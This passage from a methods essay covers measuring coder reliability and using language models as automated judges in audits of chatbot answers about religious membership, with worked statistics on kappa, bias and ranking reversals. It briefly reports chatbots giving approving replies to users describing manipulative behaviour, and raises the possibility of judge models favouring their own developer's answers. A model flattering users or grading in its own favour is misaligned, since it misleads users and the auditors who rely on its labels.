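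A kappa of 0.81 is encouraging, because coders of membership answers mainly have to decide who is committed to a claim. It may understate how well the annotators did, since kappa counts a confusion between "certain" and "probable" as heavily as one between "certain" and "certainly not". But FactBank has no category for what follows from a criterion, so the figure does not measure how well coders would recognize criterion-relative statements.

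*MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a larger collection of the same kind, had 47 annotators from a commercial company. They had to judge events from the text alone, without using outside knowledge, and mark the words that supported any label other than "certain" or "can't tell". Senior annotators checked 5 percent of the labels. Anyone whose error rate exceeded 5 percent had to retrain, and their work was redone. Two groups of annotators labeled the same 100 documents and agreed on 96.1 percent of the labels.

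We can't convert this agreement rate into a kappa without knowing how common each label is. Kappa would be about 0.95 if the five labels were equally common, and about 0.78 if nine in ten events were labelled "certain" and the rest all had the same other label.

*PARC 3.0* (Pareti, 2016) describes a collection of Wall Street Journal articles with 19,712 attributions. Three linguists did the new annotation, and two of them worked separately on about 7 percent of the news texts. Kappa doesn't suit this task, because the annotators had to find the attributions themselves rather than label ones already marked, and nobody can count the places where both marked nothing.

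Pareti instead used a measure called *agr*, which averages the share of each annotator's attributions that the other also marked. Suppose one annotator marks ten attributions, another marks eight, and seven are the same. The second found 70 percent of the first's attributions, and the first found 87.5 percent of the second's, so *agr* is about 0.79. The overall figure for Pareti's annotators was also about 0.79. If an auditor lets coders split chatbot answers into clauses themselves, *agr* is also the right measure of whether they found the same clauses.

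When the annotators had found the same attribution, their agreement was 1.00 on the word that signals it, 0.94 on the attributed content and 0.91 on the source. Agreement was only 0.46 on "supplements", such as whom the source was speaking to and when, but Pareti had deliberately defined that category loosely to see what annotators would put in it. On a small set of texts, agreement was 0.70 for attributions inside other attributions, such as "The church says that its critics deny it is Christian". Membership coders will often meet attributions like this.

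PARC also shows that annotators can agree with each other and still be far from accurate. Newell, Margolin and Ruths (2018), in *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, had their own annotators recheck 56 of its articles and found that most of the attributions had no annotation. They estimated that more than 20,000 were missing from the whole collection. This is partly because Pareti built PARC on an older, incomplete set of annotations. But Newell and colleagues also warn that annotators tend to miss attributions with unusual wording. If two annotators both miss such a case, their agreement score doesn't fall.

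Newell and colleagues' collection, PolNeAR, contains 1,008 articles from seven publishers about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in the year before the 2016 US election. Agreement on the same measure was 92.3 percent in the third of the collection that was ready when they wrote. They trained annotators on cases that had been missed or disputed in pilot studies. At weekly meetings, the annotators saw how each of them had handled the same test articles. These steps probably helped, but the articles and annotators also differed from Pareti's, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the training and meetings.

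Many of the attributions that caused trouble in the pilot studies concerned what someone believes, wants or feels, rather than what they have said. Annotators could also read "Shell's press release boasted exceptional earnings" as attributing the claim to Shell or to the document, so Newell and colleagues told them to prefer the company. A membership codebook needs a similar rule for "the church's website says".

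The high agreement in both collections is evidence that coders can find attributions, but not that they can tell when a chatbot has adopted the attributed view as its own and so made a ruling. The annotators counted "know" as well as "say" as an attribution, because both link a source to a claim. In a membership codebook, however, "Scholars know that they are Christians" is a ruling. Pareti had proposed recording the author's own stance toward what a source said, which would have separated attributions from rulings, but left it out of PARC 3.0.

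The Engagement part of the appraisal framework, by the linguists J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White, separates a bare assertion from three ways of bringing in another voice. A writer can acknowledge a view ("the church says"), distance herself from it ("the church claims") or endorse it ("the study shows"). In a membership codebook, acknowledging and distancing are attributions, and endorsing is a ruling.

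Auditors using agreement figures from Engagement studies would need to see which categories the coders confused. A coder who mistakes distancing for acknowledging misses some slant but still records an attribution, whereas one who mistakes endorsing for acknowledging misses a ruling. A single kappa for the whole scheme would count both mistakes equally.

### Two coders and 77 refusals

The best figures for chatbot answers come from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified how the models refused. Two of the researchers separately coded 100 of the 3,200 replies. They decided whether each reply complied fully, partly or not at all. If it didn't comply, they recorded the reason given, whether the refusal was explicit or implicit, and features such as an apology or the offer of an alternative.

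The coders agreed on whether the model had complied for all 100 replies (kappa = 1.0), and on the reason for each of the 77 refusals. They agreed less often on whether a refusal was explicit or implicit (kappa = 0.82). A refusal is explicit if it directly rules out the request, as in "I can't help with that", and implicit if the reader has to infer the refusal, as from "I don't feel comfortable".

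Kappa was 1.0 for what the chatbot did and 0.82 for how openly it did it, but the difference comes from two replies, too few to show that openness is harder to judge. Openness matters in membership audits because an answer can imply that Latter-day Saints are not Christians without saying so. The coders agreed on whether the refusal was explicit or implicit in 75 of 77 cases (97.4 percent), and kappa fell as far as it did because only about six refusals were implicit. One more disagreement would have lowered it to between roughly 0.7 and 0.75. The coders disagreed on three refusals about whether the model had offered an alternative, but kappa there was 0.916 because such offers were much more common.

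Neither coder found a hedge in any refusal. Chance agreement is then 1, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. The same would happen in a membership audit if a chatbot never ruled and both coders correctly recorded this. The auditor would have to report the raw agreement and test the coders on answers that contain rulings.

Coders who learned the codebook only by reading it would probably agree less often. Both coders here were study authors, and they had coded 20 to 25 replies in each of three pilot rounds, then discussed their disagreements and revised the categories.

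### Error or ambiguity

Researchers usually treat disagreement between coders as error. The coders discuss each disputed answer and agree on one label, which they then treat as correct. This makes sense when a coder has overlooked an "if", but less so when a sentence supports two readings. Two careful coders may disagree, for example, about "From a Catholic point of view, Latter-day Saints are not Christians".

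A strict rule can make coders agree on answers that are still ambiguous. Many refusals in Li and colleagues' study gave more than one reason, such as the model's guidelines and the harm the request could do. Their codebook told coders to record whichever reason stood closest to the words of refusal. This rule helps to explain why the coders agreed perfectly, but it also lets the order of two clauses decide whether a refusal is labelled as based on policy or on ethics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures make some labels "inherently ambiguous". The last-commitment rule for hybrid answers has the same weakness, even when coders apply it consistently.

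Researchers can also reduce disagreement by leaving out difficult answers. Timoneda scored pilot answers about abortion twice before checking his automated judges against his own scores. He dropped 15 answers on which his two scores differed by at least two points out of ten, and four more that he had marked as doubtful, which left 700. Dropping them is reasonable if one wants dependable scores, but when a coder disagrees with himself, the answer is often ambiguous, and an audit will contain ambiguous answers too.

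An auditor can separate error from ambiguity by asking the coders to justify each disputed label with a rule and the words it applies to. A coder who has made a mistake will usually notice it while doing this. If the coders can cite different rules for their labels, the codebook contradicts itself and needs revising. If they accept the same rule but read the sentence differently, the sentence is probably ambiguous, and it is more honest to record both labels. Newell and colleagues let their annotators flag uncertain cases as "discuss" for others to review, which recorded the doubt before anyone disagreed.

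Asking more people also helps. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes an extension of FactBank with ten judgments for each of 642 events. Annotators said whether they themselves believed that the event had happened or would happen. With ten judgments, unlike two, one can distinguish a sentence that nine readers understood the same way from one that split them evenly.

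The extension also measured something different from the original. FactBank's annotators had to set aside what they knew and judge only what the text committed each source to. The later annotators could consider whether they trusted the source. A reader who trusts the Latter-day Saint church may take "The church teaches that its members are Christians" as a "yes", while a reader who doesn't trust it learns only what the church teaches. Both have understood the sentence, and the correct label is "attribution" either way. If an auditor asks coders "Did the chatbot say yes?", she will get a mixture of answers based only on the text and answers that depend on whether the coder trusts the source.

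### Coders from the groups concerned

Latter-day Saints and evangelical Protestants might label the same answer differently, as might Ahmadis and other Muslims. The agreement studies above used linguists, contractors or the researchers themselves as annotators, and none compared annotators who had a stake in a dispute with annotators who didn't.

Members of a group and outsiders may well code the same answer differently. An outsider may read "Latter-day Saints worship a different Jesus" as a statement about doctrine that leaves membership open, while a Latter-day Saint who has often heard it from people who deny that he is a Christian may read it as a ruling. Similarly, many Ahmadis consider "Qadiani" an insult, but a coder who knows the word only from Pakistani law may think it is the group's ordinary name. Members know something about how people use these words that outsiders may not. But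 they may also be quicker to see hostility where there is none, and people who reject the group's claim may be slower to notice a ruling they agree with.

An auditor could test whether coders' religious affiliation affects their coding by having two Latter-day Saints and two evangelicals separately code the same answers. Suppose kappa is 0.80 between coders of the same faith and 0.60 between each Latter-day Saint and each evangelical. That gap shows that the two groups are reading the answers differently. The average over all six pairings, 0.67, would hide the gap and look like the result of ordinary carelessness. The auditor should then check the direction of the disagreements. If the Latter-day Saints found more rulings against their church and the evangelicals found more in its favor, both groups may be noticing mainly the rulings they dislike.

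Using only outsiders would avoid this problem and probably raise agreement, but outsiders can all miss the same things, as PARC's annotators did with unusual attributions. Recruiting coders from both sides and recording commitment and slant in separate fields would be better. "Many Muslims say that Qadianis are not Muslims" is an attribution no matter who reads it, and an Ahmadi coder can record the insult under slant. If the groups still disagree about commitment after training, the auditor should publish a ruling rate for each group of coders, because an average would describe neither group's reading.

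## Language models as automated coders

Timoneda's audit produced 27,900 answers to direct questions, including those on gun control. At two minutes each, one person would need 930 hours, or about 23 working weeks, to code them once, and a reliability check would require a second person. Timoneda used two language models instead, and the AllFaith researchers also used one. The results of such audits depend on how well the models apply the codebook.

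### The case for automation

An automated coder is a language model that labels answers using the same codebook as a human coder. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that models can be cheaper than human annotators. Using a model also makes it easier to correct a codebook. If auditors realize halfway through that they need a rule for "recognize as", they can add one and have the model recode everything, whereas few could afford to pay people to start again.

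A model applies the same instructions to the first answer and the last, while a person may get tired or gradually become stricter. But a model that miscodes "recognize as" as a ruling will probably do so throughout the audit, whereas several people who misread sentences in different ways may make errors that partly cancel out.

This constancy also lasts only while the model remains available and unchanged, and companies often update or withdraw their models. An auditor can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on her own computers. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Side Are You On?* with Google's Gemma-3-27B, the most capable model they could run locally, though a stronger commercial model might have made fewer mistakes.

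### A coding procedure

The steps below mostly have precedents in published studies, but the procedure as a whole is as untested as the codebook.

The auditor first turns the codebook into a prompt. It should contain the definitions, the commitment test and the boundary cases with their correct labels. It should also include the user's question, since nobody can code a bare "Yes" without it. The central instruction might read:

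> Copy out each clause that makes a claim about membership. For each one, state who is committed to the claim (the chatbot, a party or nobody), which criterion the clause names, if any, and whether it points to "belongs", "does not belong" or neither. Do not consider whether the claim is true.

The auditor should take the examples in the prompt from pilot answers and keep those answers out of the test. In their study of refusals, Li and colleagues adapted their codebook for human coders to GPT-5.5 and added 25 examples from the pilot rounds, none of which were among the 100 replies they used to test the model.

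The auditor then deletes product and company names to hide which system wrote each answer, because a model might favor answers from its own developer. The model may still recognize a familiar style. The prompt also shouldn't reveal what the auditor expects to find. In the AllFaith conversion study, the prompt described the task as detecting bias, and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the scores.

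The model copies out each clause and labels it, and a simple program combines the labels into a result for the whole answer. If the model gave the whole answer one label, it would have to both interpret the clauses and decide how to combine them, and the auditor couldn't tell which step had gone wrong. A text search for the copied clauses will also reveal any that the model made up.

Next, people label a sample of the answers and settle their disagreements, which gives the auditor reference labels to compare with the model's. The sample should include answers from every system in the audit, and the annotators should not see the model's labels. Osman and colleagues' annotators did see Gemma's label and decided whether it was correct. That is quicker, but an unsure annotator may accept the model's label.

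Finally, the auditor reports the model's errors for each category and each system. Two useful measures are precision, the share of the model's "ruling" labels that match the reference labels, and recall, the share of the reference rulings that the model found. Suppose people find 20 rulings in 100 answers from one chatbot, and the model labels 25 answers as rulings, 18 of them correctly. Its recall is 18/20, or 90 percent, and its precision is 18/25, or 72 percent. The model has labeled 91 of the 100 answers correctly, but its labels give a ruling rate of 25 percent instead of 20.

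### Policy or ethics

Li and colleagues' test is the closest to what a membership audit would need. They distinguished refusals based on policy, such as "My guidelines don't allow this", from refusals based on ethics, such as "This would harm people". The chatbot cites someone else's rule in a policy refusal but gives its own judgment in an ethical one. Coders of membership answers face a similar choice between an attribution and a ruling.

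| What GPT-5.5 had to decide | Matched the reference label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply complied | 95.0% | 0.857 |
| The reason for the refusal | 93.5% | 0.860 |
| Whether the refusal was explicit or implicit | 98.7% | 0.882 |
| Whether the reply openly called the request wrong | 90.9% | 0.791 |
| Whether the reply gave other help instead | 83.1% | 0.605 |
| Whether the reply implied that an alternative was morally better | 80.5% | 0.585 |

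GPT-5.5 gave the correct reason for 72 of the 77 refusals, while the two human coders had agreed on all 77. With so few refusals, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent.

The model did worst on implied moral judgments, which suggests that models will record a chatbot's commitments more accurately than its slant. But it did almost as badly on whether the chatbot had given other help, which involves no moral judgment.

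### Mixed answers

Models disagree most about answers that contain two kinds of statement. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 messages in which users described manipulative, self-important or callous behavior and asked for approval. They sent these to four chatbots and had GPT-4o label each reply as "reinforcing" if it approved of the behavior, "corrective" if it challenged it, "ambivalent" if it did both (typically in the form "I understand, but"), or a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled the same replies.

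| Category | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcing | 29 | 32 | 26 |
| Corrective | 694 | 614 | 614 |
| Ambivalent | 39 | 116 | 35 |

GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 88.7 percent of the replies, but GPT-4o coded 5 percent as ambivalent and Claude coded 15 percent as ambivalent. In 85 of the 87 disagreements, one model had chosen "ambivalent" and the other had not, so one model almost never coded approval where the other coded criticism.

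In 78 of the 87 disagreements, GPT-4o called the reply corrective and Claude called it ambivalent. Henestrosa and colleagues explain that GPT-4o usually classified a reply by its prevailing signal. It applied something like the larger-part rule for hybrid answers, while Claude came closer to recording every kind of statement it found. Both may have interpreted the sentences correctly and differed only in how much approval they required to call a critical reply ambivalent. If an auditor has the model label clauses and a program combine the labels, this source of disagreement disappears, though the models may still label some clauses differently.

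People also found the categories hard to apply. Three annotators labeled 55 replies, and all three agreed on only 28. At least two agreed on 52, and Henestrosa and colleagues used the majority label as the reference for these. GPT-4o matched the reference on 43 of those 52, but the majority agreed with only 8 of its 13 "ambivalent" labels. The 55 replies came from an earlier set of chatbots, including GPT-3.5, not from the four in the final study. Henestrosa and colleagues argue that the result carries over because the messages, categories and prompt were the same. But newer chatbots may mix approval and criticism in subtler ways, and a check on the older replies couldn't show that.

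### Answers that divide human coders

A model can also look inaccurate because the people it is compared with disagree. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness, then compared the labels with those of individual annotators. Disagreement among the annotators was the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator, ahead of the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

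Brown and colleagues point out that part of this result is arithmetic. If ten people split five to five over whether a comment is toxic, a model can agree with only half of them, whichever label it picks, but if they split nine to one, it can agree with nine. The rest may arise because comments that are hard for people to classify are also hard for models. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle difficult comments better, but the same arithmetic limit applies to them.

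An auditor should report a model's errors separately for answers on which the human coders were unanimous and answers on which they split. An error on a unanimous answer is probably a real mistake. When the coders split and settled on a label after discussion, the model's label may match a reading that one of them had defended.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether models' labels matched some groups of annotators more closely than others. They found only small differences by gender, race and education, and the group with the closest match changed from one dataset to another. This is mildly reassuring, but they didn't compare annotators by religion, so we don't know whose label a model would tend to match if Latter-day Saints and evangelicals coded an answer differently.

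### An error confined to one system

Israelsen and colleagues checked GPT 5.4's grades in the AllFaith conversion study against those of six people from their research group. Each person rated the same 28 replies, four for each score that GPT 5.4 had given on the study's seven-point scale of encouragement. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which suits numerical ratings:

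ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from disagreement between raters)

If the raters agree perfectly, the last term is 0 and the ICC is 1. The ICC was 0.96 among the six people and 0.90 between GPT 5.4 and their average.

These figures are high, but the ICC depends on how much the answers vary. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 7 have a variance of 4, so an ICC of 0.90 implies a disagreement variance of about 0.44. If the same raters disagreed just as much about answers spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, where the variance is 0.67, the ICC would be only 0.60. In the sample, 16 of the 28 replies had a strong score (1, 2, 6 or 7), but Israelsen and colleagues describe a rate of strong scores above 20 percent as unusually high in the audit itself. GPT 5.4's agreement with people on typical replies may therefore have been well below 0.90.

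The way they chose GPT 5.4 has a similar weakness. They compared six models and picked the one that scored the same reply most consistently and agreed most closely with the others. Neither consistency nor agreement shows whether the scores are right. They also used a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences, so a model that scored every reply a point too high could still have come first.

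Israelsen and colleagues report that GPT 5.4 scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies as 0.8 points more encouraging than people did. But their explanation implies that GPT 5.4 should have scored the replies as less encouraging. They write that when Gemini described two religions as compatible, people took this as strong encouragement to convert, while GPT 5.4 tended to take it as discouragement because the user would keep their old beliefs.

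The scores in the paper's appendix show that the reported figure is right but the explanation is wrong. GPT 5.4 scored five of the six Gemini replies higher than people did, including both of the replies that Israelsen and colleagues quote to support their explanation. One of these calls moving from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution". People gave it an average of 5.7, and GPT 5.4 gave it a 7.

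The problem may not be specific to Gemini. GPT 5.4 gave four replies from other systems a 6 or 7, also about 0.8 points too high. It scored four replies at 2, and the human average was higher for each. So it seems to use the ends of the scale more readily than people do, and Gemini happened to have many encouraging replies in the sample. The "near-perfect" agreement that Israelsen and colleagues report for the other systems describes the averages better than the individual scores. For DeepSeek, the average difference was zero because GPT 5.4 scored some replies up to 1.2 points too high and others up to 1.5 points too low.

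Because audits compare systems, an error confined to one system matters more than an error of the same size shared by all of them. If GPT 5.4 scored every system's replies 0.8 points too high, the ranking would stay the same. If it overscores only Gemini's replies by that amount, the average over all 20 systems rises by 0.04, but the gap between Gemini and every other system is wrong by 0.8. Gemini's supportiveness rises by 1.6, because that measure adds the scores for joining and leaving a religion. Its asymmetry, which subtracts one from the other, stays the same unless the error is larger for some conversions than for others.

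Membership audits are especially prone to this kind of error because chatbots reuse phrases. Suppose one chatbot often writes that Latter-day Saints are "widely recognized as Christian", which is an attribution to unnamed people. An automated coder that codes this phrase as a ruling could make the same mistake in hundreds of that chatbot's answers and in hardly any of the other chatbots' answers.

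The published checks are too small to find such errors. The 28 AllFaith replies came from only five of the 20 systems, and none came from Grok 4.20, the system with the strongest asymmetries. Osman and colleagues, who studied how models respond to politicians' posts, audited seven open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They checked Gemma's labels on 35 cases, about five per open-weight model and none from the OpenAI models. Gemma was right about 31 of the 35 direct replies and 28 of the 35 comments written to accompany a shared post. With so few cases per model, they could easily have missed a problem with the labels for one model.

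### Judges that were also audited

Timoneda's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed on 93.9 percent of their labels, and their scores for each answer's position correlated at 0.923. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because models trained on similar text may misread answers in the same way.

A human coder also annotated a subsample of 700 classifications. The human's scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the judges' scores, and 78 percent of the answers were within one point. The two correlations come from different sets of answers, so the drop may not be entirely due to the judges. Still, it is consistent with the suspicion that models resemble each other more than they resemble a person.

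The correlation may cover fewer than 700 answers, because Timoneda left refusals unscored in his main analysis and so probably excluded them from this check. It also measures how well the coders placed a position on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas a ruling rate depends on first deciding whether an answer takes a position at all.

Timoneda left out answers on which the judges disagreed. This removes some mistakes, but it may also remove many hybrids, if his judges split over mixed answers as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In a membership audit, hybrids would need the most careful coding. A better policy is to have a person code the answers on which judges disagree, which would be about 1,700 of Timoneda's 27,900.

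Both judges were also among the six systems in the audit, so each graded its own answers. Timoneda therefore recalculated every result using each judge's scores alone. All his findings on refusal and on accommodating users kept their direction and statistical significance. This is good evidence that the findings didn't result from either judge's bias toward its own answers or from leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed. It can't rule out an error that both judges made, which only a comparison with human labels could reveal.

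### Deciding whether a model can replace a person

Auditors need a standard for how good an automated coder has to be. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon and colleagues (2025) ask whether the model is about as good as one more human coder. Requiring it to match the reference labels perfectly would be unfair, because human coders don't match them perfectly either.

The test takes each human coder in turn and compares that person and the model with the remaining coders. Let ρʰ be the share of answers on which the person matches the others at least as well as the model does, and ρᶠ the share on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does. Ties count toward both. The auditor also chooses a margin, ε, which allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. The model wins against that person if the data are strong enough to reject the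 hypothesis that

ρʰ − ρᶠ ≥ ε

If the model wins against at least half of the human coders, Calderon and colleagues conclude that it can replace them.

Suppose one coder and the model do equally well on 80 of 100 answers, the coder does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. Then ρʰ is 0.92, ρᶠ is 0.88, and the difference is 0.04. If ε is 0.1, the difference is within the margin, but 100 answers are too few to be confident of that (*p* is about 0.09), so the model doesn't win. With 300 answers in the same proportions, *p* falls to about 0.01 and the model wins. Because the test requires evidence that the difference is within the margin, an auditor can't pass it by collecting too little data to notice a problem.

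But a model could pass and still be useless for measuring a ruling rate. Suppose 100 answers contain three rulings, and every human coder finds all three. A model that never uses the label "ruling" does worse than each coder on three answers and ties on the other 97. The difference is 0.03, which is significantly below a margin of 0.1, so the model wins against every human coder. To prevent this, the auditor should use a test sample in which rulings are common. She should also run the test separately for each chatbot, since a pooled result could hide an error confined to one of them.

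The original test requires all the coders to have labeled the same answers, which is expensive in a large audit. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers, picks a fixed number of human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. If agreement among the labels isn't meaningfully lower after the replacement, the test supports using the model.

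In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in about half of the setups. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so success on another task is weak evidence that it can code membership answers. About 100 items were often enough for the test. An auditor testing 100 answers from each of six chatbots would need human labels for 600 answers. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours per coder, compared with 930 hours for coding every answer in an audit the size of Timoneda's.

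## How coding decisions change what an audit concludes

Two auditors could code the same answers without mistakes and still disagree about which chatbot rules more often. Suppose they both code 100 answers from chatbot A and 100 from chatbot B, and both get the following hypothetical counts.

| | Plain rulings | Hybrids that end in a ruling | Attributions | Criterion-relative statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
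| Chatbot A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Chatbot B | 35 | 5 | 40 | 20 |

The first auditor codes each answer by its last commitment, so hybrids count as rulings, and the ruling rate is 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. The second auditor codes each answer by the larger part of its text. If every hybrid has more words about the parties than about its conclusion, hybrids count as attributions, and the ruling rates are 20 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

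Both gaps would pass a standard significance test, with *p* values of about 0.005 and 0.02. But the test only measures how easily chance variation in the chatbots' answers could produce a gap this large. It can't show either auditor the effect of the coding rule, which is the only difference here because the answers are the same.

A codebook that doesn't mention hybrids leaves coders to decide how to count them. If they count a share *w* of the hybrids as rulings, A's rate is 20 + 40*w* percent and B's is 35 + 5*w* percent, so the rates are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 43 percent. A's rate is higher if coders count half the hybrids as rulings (40 percent to 37.5), but B's is higher if they count a third (36.7 percent to 33.3).

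The ranking reverses only if the chatbot with fewer plain rulings has more hybrids, and its lead in hybrids is larger than the gap in plain rulings. This could easily happen, because a developer who trains a chatbot to mention every side before it answers will turn many of its plain rulings into hybrids.

### Refusals scored as moderation

A similar reversal occurs in Timoneda's data on abortion. His main measure of accommodation is how far a system's position moves toward the user's for each step the user moves on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. He calculated it using only the answers that took a position, then again with every refusal scored at 5, the midpoint of his scale for answers.

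| System | Positions only | Refusals scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude | 0.30 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek accommodates users most by the first measure, and GPT by the second. Gemma refused every time, so it has no positions to compare. DeepSeek took a position in only 16 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, and those positions averaged 0.09, or almost total opposition to legal abortion. Scoring the other 84 percent of answers at 5 raises the average to about 4.2. Timoneda had defined 4 to 6 as neutral, so DeepSeek looks moderate even though it expressed no moderate views to these users.

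On climate change, the same scoring makes Gemma look more accommodating, raising its figure from 0.20 to 0.69, above Grok's 0.56. Gemma refused nearly half the time when the user was a climate skeptic and hardly ever otherwise, so counting refusals as 5s lowers only its average for skeptics. But when Gemma did answer skeptics, it mostly stated the scientific consensus, while Grok told them outright in about a quarter of its answers that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

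Midpoint scoring can also hide a change between versions of a product. With it, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But among answers that took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 to 4.41.

Averaging scores with refusals counted as 5 mixes how often a system answers with what it says, although there is a case for doing so, since a user who reads a balanced survey may come away with a middling impression. An auditor of membership questions would make the same mistake by scoring "belongs" as 1, "does not belong" as −1 and everything else as 0. A chatbot that gave 90 attributions and ruled against the Latter-day Saints ten times would average −0.1, which looks close to neutral even though all its rulings went the same way. The auditor should report the rate and direction of rulings separately.

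### When the result depends on the judge

In the 50 conversations where the user had revealed nothing, DeepSeek's refusal rate on the harmless question about pineapple on pizza was 0.90 under Timoneda's two automated judges and 0.18 under GPT-5.5 alone. The judges differed in whether they coded a light-hearted non-answer as expressing a view.

The drop is so large because Timoneda excluded the answers on which the judges disagreed. A rate of 0.18 is 9 refusals out of 50, but a rate of 0.90 is possible only if the judges agreed on ten answers, nine of them refusals. The higher figure therefore describes a fifth of the conversations. Timoneda says he bases no claim on it, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would think that DeepSeek usually refuses to discuss pizza.

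Dropping disputed answers would distort the invented audits too. If two judges disagreed about every hybrid and the auditor dropped them all, A would have 20 rulings in 60 answers (33 percent) and B would have 35 in 95 (37 percent). The results would no longer show that A tends to rule at the end of a survey.

The judges misread one-word answers about Nazism, which lowered the average scores after the second request for a straight answer to 7.30 for Grok and 5.26 for Gemma. On Timoneda's scale, 5.26 means declining to make any moral judgment. Both averages rose to 10 once Timoneda read the answers in context.

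Bare answers caused more trouble when the user ended the abortion conversations by asking whether people should have "free access" to guns. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0, the most permissive position, and nearly every bare "No" as 6. Claude Opus 4.8 scored both as 5. Timoneda tested whether systems adjusted their answers on guns to the views users had expressed on abortion, and found that only Grok did. Grok's slope was 0.27 (*p* = 0.001) when the two judges' scores were averaged and 0.43 with GPT-5.5's scores alone. With Claude's scores alone it was 0.11, which is not statistically significant.

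This is one of the five main findings in Timoneda's introduction, and it is an exception to the general stability of his results. The finding is probably right anyway, because Claude gave opposite answers the same score, which erases the difference he was looking for. The difference appears in a simple count that uses neither judge's scale. Among Grok's answers that took a position on guns, a bare "Yes" made up 35 percent of those to strongly conservative users and none of those to liberal users. But an auditor who had used only Claude would have reported no effect.

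His main results on refusal and accommodation held under either judge. DeepSeek's slope on abortion, for example, was 1.56 under GPT-5.5 and 1.49 under Claude, and its refusal rate was 72 or 76 percent, depending on the judge. The choice of judge mattered little for these results because the differences between users were large and most of the answers were long enough to interpret on their own.

### Model labels and wrong conclusions

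*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested on a much larger scale whether automated coding leads researchers to wrong conclusions. Eighteen language models produced 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published datasets, such as classifying sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing statements than Labour ones. An auditor who asks whether one chatbot has a higher ruling rate than another is testing the same kind of hypothesis.

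One study tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each model's labels. It counted a model's conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction. For GPT-4o, the best model by this measure, those rates were 26, 32 and 4 percent. The overall risk is half their sum, 31 percent, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels would score 53 percent, and the smallest models did little better.

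The standard is harsh near the 0.05 threshold. If the human labels give a *p* value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the model's conclusion counts as wrong, although the evidence has hardly changed. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained common far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 41 percent on average.

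Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between this risk and how well human annotators agreed. If that is right, two coders with a kappa of 0.9 can't assume that a model will do well on the same task. But the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was perfect on most of the tasks where they could calculate it. With so little variation in agreement, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

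They also found that prompt style hardly mattered. Whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15 percent of the total. The codebook still needs care, because their prompts described the same categories in different ways, whereas a rule that hybrids count as attributions changes which answers count as rulings.

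A researcher can also search for the result she wants, even when the average effect is small. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 percent of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

The study used GPT-4o and open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and much more capable models have appeared since. Searches turned up no direct reply to the study and no replication with current models, so 31 percent is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of an audit in late 2026. Larger models did better in the study, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk only from 37 to 32 percent.

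Better models may make fewer mistakes but still make them unevenly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that a model with 95 percent accuracy can still bias a study's results if its errors are related to what the study is measuring. In a comparison of chatbots, this happens when the automated coder miscodes one chatbot's answers more often than another's.

### Correcting for errors that differ by system

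Suppose chatbots C and D both rule in half of their answers, but C rules in plain sentences and D in roundabout ones. The automated coder's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of actual rulings that it labels as rulings. Its *specificity* is the share of non-rulings that it labels as non-rulings. Both are 0.90 for C, but for D sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95.

If θ is the true ruling rate, the coder will report

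observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For C this is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50, because the missed rulings and the false ones cancel out. For D it is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.325. The auditor would report that C rules in 50 percent of its answers and D in 32.5 percent, although the two chatbots behave the same way.

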